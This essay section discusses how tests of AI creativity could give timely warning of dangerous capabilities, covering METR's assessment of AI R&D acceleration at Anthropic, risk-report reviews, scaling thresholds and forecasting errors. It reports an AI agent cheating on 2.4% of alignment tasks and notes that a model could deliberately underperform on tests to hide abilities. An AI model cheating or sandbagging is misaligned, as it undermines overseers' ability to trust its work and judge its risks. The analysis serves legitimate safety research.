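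The results of 2026 meet parts of this test. OpenAI's model solved problems across many areas of mathematics, mostly with one prompt each, so its successes are not isolated and needed little preparation. The Riemann proof contains a very long series of intermediate results that build on each other. But in both cases people stated the mathematical problem at the start, while the system Ruthenis describes would have to notice the problem in the middle of other work. It is also unclear how many of the intermediate results are new abstractions and how many are just steps.

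Founding a field is further away and would be much harder to recognise. In late 2025 Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reported that some mathematicians expected AI to solve conjectures on a massive scale and to invent new fields of study. Within a year, OpenAI's release went a long way towards fulfilling the first prediction. The second also depends on other researchers, who would have to take up the system's questions, find its concepts helpful, and keep working on the subject after the first results were no longer news.

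## Whether a positive result would come in time

Nobody can recognise a new research field until other people have moved into it, which may take decades. That delay is acceptable if the aim is only to learn whether machines can be creative, but the result may come too late to warn people before a creative machine has serious effects.

A test can serve as a warning only if its first positive result comes before those effects, with a lead time longer than people need to respond. They might have to investigate the system, tighten security, or persuade rival companies and governments to agree on rules. If that takes a year, a lead time of nine months is too short.

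Suppose the test is whether a system can found a field. A system with that ability could probably also find better ways to build AI, which would speed up work on its successors while other researchers were still deciding whether its new field was worth joining. The consequences would then come before the positive result, so the lead time would be negative.

Lesser achievements have a milder form of the same problem. In a discussion with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a commenter suggested watching for a language model to produce a new concept that more than 10% of people in a field use, or that leads to a widely cited paper. Both signs take time to appear. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If a model published such a concept in December 2026 and the field took five years to adopt it, the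 test would turn positive almost four years after OpenAI's target date.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a system able to found fields could also speed up AI research. New ideas for AI need testing on expensive computers, so even a brilliant system might have to wait for its experiments. But historians would take many years to agree that it had founded a field, which would leave time to run them.

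### Three invented tests

Another weakness of a very demanding test is that people learn almost nothing when a system fails it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new system is creative (all numbers in this example are invented). Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 would be creative and 700 would not.

The hardest test is to found a new field within a year. If 5% of the 300 creative systems pass and none of the other 700 do, there are 15 passes. Of the 985 systems that fail, 285 are creative, or 29%, so failing lowers the probability that a system is creative by only one percentage point. It is therefore a mistake to take comfort from the fact that no AI has founded a field, because most creative systems wouldn't have founded one yet.

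The easiest test is to win a new game that is similar to known ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 systems are creative, and 95% of the creative systems and 80% of the uncreative ones pass. Then 285 of the 845 systems that pass are creative, or 34%, which is barely above the initial 30%. A failure would change the estimate more, but few systems would fail.

A test between these passes 70% of creative systems and 10% of uncreative ones. That gives 210 + 70 = 280 passes, 75% of them by creative systems. Of the 720 systems that fail, 90 (12.5%) are creative. Either result changes the estimate a great deal.

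| Test | Creative systems that pass | Uncreative systems that pass | Chance of creativity after a pass | Chance of creativity after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a field in a year | 5% | 0% | 100% | 29% |
| Win a game close to known ones | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Middle test | 70% | 10% | 75% | 12.5% |

If creative systems pass with probability *c* and uncreative ones with probability *u*, the general rule is:

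P(creative | pass) = 0.3*c* / (0.3*c* + 0.7*u*)

The middle test depends heavily on its low *u*. If contamination or borrowed insights let 40% of uncreative systems pass, the chance that a passing system is creative falls from 75% to 43%. An invented world that requires an unfamiliar quantity or a field withheld from training might be a middle test. Nobody knows the true pass rates for either, because there is no group of AI systems that everyone agrees are creative.

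### Whether danger requires new ideas

All three tests could fail as warnings if an uncreative system can be dangerous. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, doesn't mainly depend on the kind of creativity they were discussing. AI companies are focusing on models' ability to program and carry out long tasks, partly because it helps automate the companies' own research. If AI did the laborious parts, engineers would have more time to think creatively, and important new training methods would arrive more often.

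Demski gave two examples of such methods. Training on people's ratings of answers helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT in 2022, and training on problems with checkable answers produced the reasoning models of 2024. He thought models could keep some basic weaknesses and still be good enough to take over much of the work of fixing them.

An attendee at one of their discussions compared this to whack-a-mole. Critics of AI safety plans often say that fixing problems one by one isn't enough, because there will always be another that nobody foresaw. Perhaps the same applies to people who expect to fix language models' weaknesses that way. Demski replied that a single missed problem with a superintelligent system could be fatal, whereas researchers who fail to make a model more capable can try again.

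A commenter on one of Benson-Tilsen's essays went further, arguing that people rarely invent powerful new concepts that change practical and strategic reasoning, and that such concepts spread slowly. The commenter concluded that an AI system that skilfully used the concepts already in books could improve itself and become far better than people at strategy. If it later needed new concepts, it could test them in simulations, discard the ones that didn't match reality, and retrain itself on the rest.

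Benson-Tilsen answered that he didn't think language models were skilled users of existing concepts. He also said his claim was that a system that produced new concepts would probably have other properties that make it frightening, not that the lack of new concepts was an obstacle. On this view a positive result is good evidence of danger, but a system could test negative and still be dangerous.

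He gave Demski a different answer, agreeing that automation could speed up the research that leads to general AI but thinking it unlikely to do so by much more than a factor of two. He said that people with ten times as much spare time don't produce the necessary ideas ten times as fast, because most people never have one, lucky people have one, and a rare genius has several. He also thought the leading companies were working on something else, so it mattered little if they did it three times faster. He put the chance that their work would lead to general AI by 2030 below 4%, while Demski put it at about 60%.

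### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on speed. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems and their risks. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The team attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which mainly assisted human researchers instead of working alone. It saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks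 several times during the study.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives reasons for caution. The estimated factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusions.

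Even doubling the pace of AI progress may require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the research speeds up, it has to more than double its pace for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that it would have to speed up by a factor of about 2 to 3. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

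Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × experiments)

With the same supply of experiments, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easy improvements first. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a similar figure, according to the Indian Express. They considered themselves about 12 times as productive on average, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

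Other assumptions lead to much lower ceilings. Commenters discussed one of these under an analysis of Anthropic's productivity by Thomas Kwa of METR. If a researcher spends half their time writing code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then making the coding instantaneous at most doubles output, because the other work still takes as long. Another commenter said their team had experienced something similar: they could test product ideas faster, but found good ones about as often as before.

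The assessment doesn't settle the dispute between Demski and Benson-Tilsen. A doubling is roughly the most Benson-Tilsen considered likely, but he was talking about research he thinks these companies aren't doing. Scores on well-specified tasks can't show whether Anthropic is also getting closer to the ideas he considers missing. The assessment does show that AI can speed up a leading company's work while people still supply the most important contributions, a serious consequence that came before any AI system had founded a field.

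Faster progress also shortens the lead time a test gives. Suppose a test turns positive when a system is 18 months of ordinary progress away from being dangerous. If progress is twice as fast, the danger arrives in nine months, but a government needs as long as before to pass a law.

### Automated alignment researchers

An experiment at Anthropic in August 2026 shows more clearly what AI can do in research without founding a field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that did research in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents reduced all ten of the known failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

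People had already identified these failures and found ways to measure them, so the agents didn't need to come up with a new question. They could propose a method, see whether the measurements improved, and try again. Demski expected AI to take over this sort of work first. The comparison with the human researchers also used the agents' best methods, and an agent that can easily try many methods is more likely to find a good one.

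An agent that reduces deception by recombining known techniques is still useful, even if the result has only been shown in a small model. But the same kind of agent could probably also help make models more capable, since many ways of doing that have measurable results too. According to Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026), Claude also tried to cheat 2.4% of the time, so even an uncreative AI researcher may need supervision, especially if it works faster than people can check its work.

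### Safety decisions that depend on what models cannot do

Companies and their reviewers already rely on judgements about what models can't do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October assessment for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

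Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, but the reviewers' conclusion shows why the timing of tests matters. A judgement based on a model's limits may stop being true when the company trains the next model. If the reviewers learn about a new ability only after the model has used it, they will go on calling the risk low for too long.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of its argument, including the possibilities that capabilities will change suddenly with scale and that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. A creativity test could miss hidden abilities, because a model that deliberately did badly would look the same as one with no ideas.

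Anthropic also has a threshold for AI's effect on AI research. It is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it plans to manage severe risks. As Cotra describes the version that took effect in July, the threshold has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
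- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The threshold sensibly leaves out creativity, because a company can double its pace with many small improvements, none of which contains a new concept. But the first condition measures a consequence, so if Anthropic waits until it has observed the doubling, it will have no lead time before the doubling, although it may still have some before worse consequences. The word "expects" lets the company act sooner if it has a reliable forecast.

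The first disputes over this threshold suggest that a warning can easily come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, nearly four months passed before the public heard about it. That same week, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought the company had already met it.

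A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold had not been met. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that this was hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. The estimate included a later internal model, so it doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's decision, but Mowshowitz considers the models close in ability. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

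Crossing a threshold doesn't guarantee a response either. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Getting several companies to respond together is harder still. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Estimates of the lead time needed should include time for such disagreements.

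### Forecasts that were too slow

Any estimate of lead time depends on a forecast of when the consequences will come, and such forecasts have a poor record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions about the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

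The largest errors were about mathematics. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with a prize of a million dollars each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, about 28 years before the median estimate.

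One of Todd's explanations is having expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. A tester who made the same assumption would have treated a high FrontierMath score as an early sign that AI would solve important open problems years later, but the two happened at almost the same time.

Todd also misread low scores. When a score follows an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.37% in March to 7.8% in July, which is more than four doublings, though most people would have called both scores failures.

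Not every forecast was too slow. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd's own prediction of AI companies' revenue may prove too high. A single unexpected acceleration could also make many forecasts wrong at once, so these errors are weaker evidence of a permanent bias than the same number of independent errors would be. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff also underestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, and one forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The next acceleration may be no easier to foresee.

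### Getting earlier notice

A graded series of tasks would give more warning than a single hard one. The series could start with games whose rules the player must discover, then move to invented worlds with a missing quantity and to concepts withheld from training. Near the end, models would have to produce useful new concepts in an active field of research. The tester would track how far each model got and how much help it needed.

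Partial progress can often be measured before a system passes a test. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on difficult biology problems for up to 16 hours. Mowshowitz reports that graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The card also says that Mythos 5.2 often overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. If a model got better at judging novelty, the improvement would show up in this kind of exercise long before the model founded a new field.

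The share of research that models lead is another graded measure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list that puts Claude's share of AI development tasks at 26%. Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's data, expects Claude to be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. A high share would show how much depends on whether models are creative, though it wouldn't prove that they are.

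The series should also include feats that people perform early in life. A commenter asked Benson-Tilsen what would convince him that an AI was as clever as a four-year-old, and he suggested learning from very few examples. Another participant proposed creating a creole. Adults who have to communicate without a common language may develop a pidgin, a simplified language that nobody speaks natively. Children who grow up with it can turn it into a full language, called a creole. Testers could give a model an invented pidgin and see whether it develops the pidgin into a more expressive language with a consistent grammar. The test would be difficult to score, and models have read about real creoles, but passing it wouldn't require genius, and testers wouldn't have to wait years for other researchers.

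Testers also need to repeat the series with fresh items. Running the previous model on the new items would show whether a higher score came from a better model or easier items. In the invented example, a system that passed the middle test once had a 75% chance of being creative. If it passed a second, independent version with the same pass rates, the chance would rise to about 95%. But two versions are rarely independent, because a trick that works on one may also work on the other.

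Testing once a year would be too slow for the pace of 2026, though it would be a reasonable minimum. It could have missed the whole rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, which took about six months. A tester who wants a warning about AI research also has to test the unreleased models used for it. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and was using such models for its own research.

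Finally, testers should write down their predictions before they see the results. Benson-Tilsen did something like this in early 2026, when he said he would be surprised if AI generated interesting new concepts on a par with people's within a year and a half. Testers should also record what counts as a pass, how many uncreative systems they expect to pass, and what will happen if the system being tested passes. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did not state what number in its biology exercise would have triggered the next threshold. Without such a number, people can always decide that the latest score is only slightly worse than the last.

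The record should include the expected lead time, with a generous allowance for error. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it came within three points of that score in about a quarter of the expected time. If a tester expects two years between a positive result and serious consequences, the same proportional error would leave six months.
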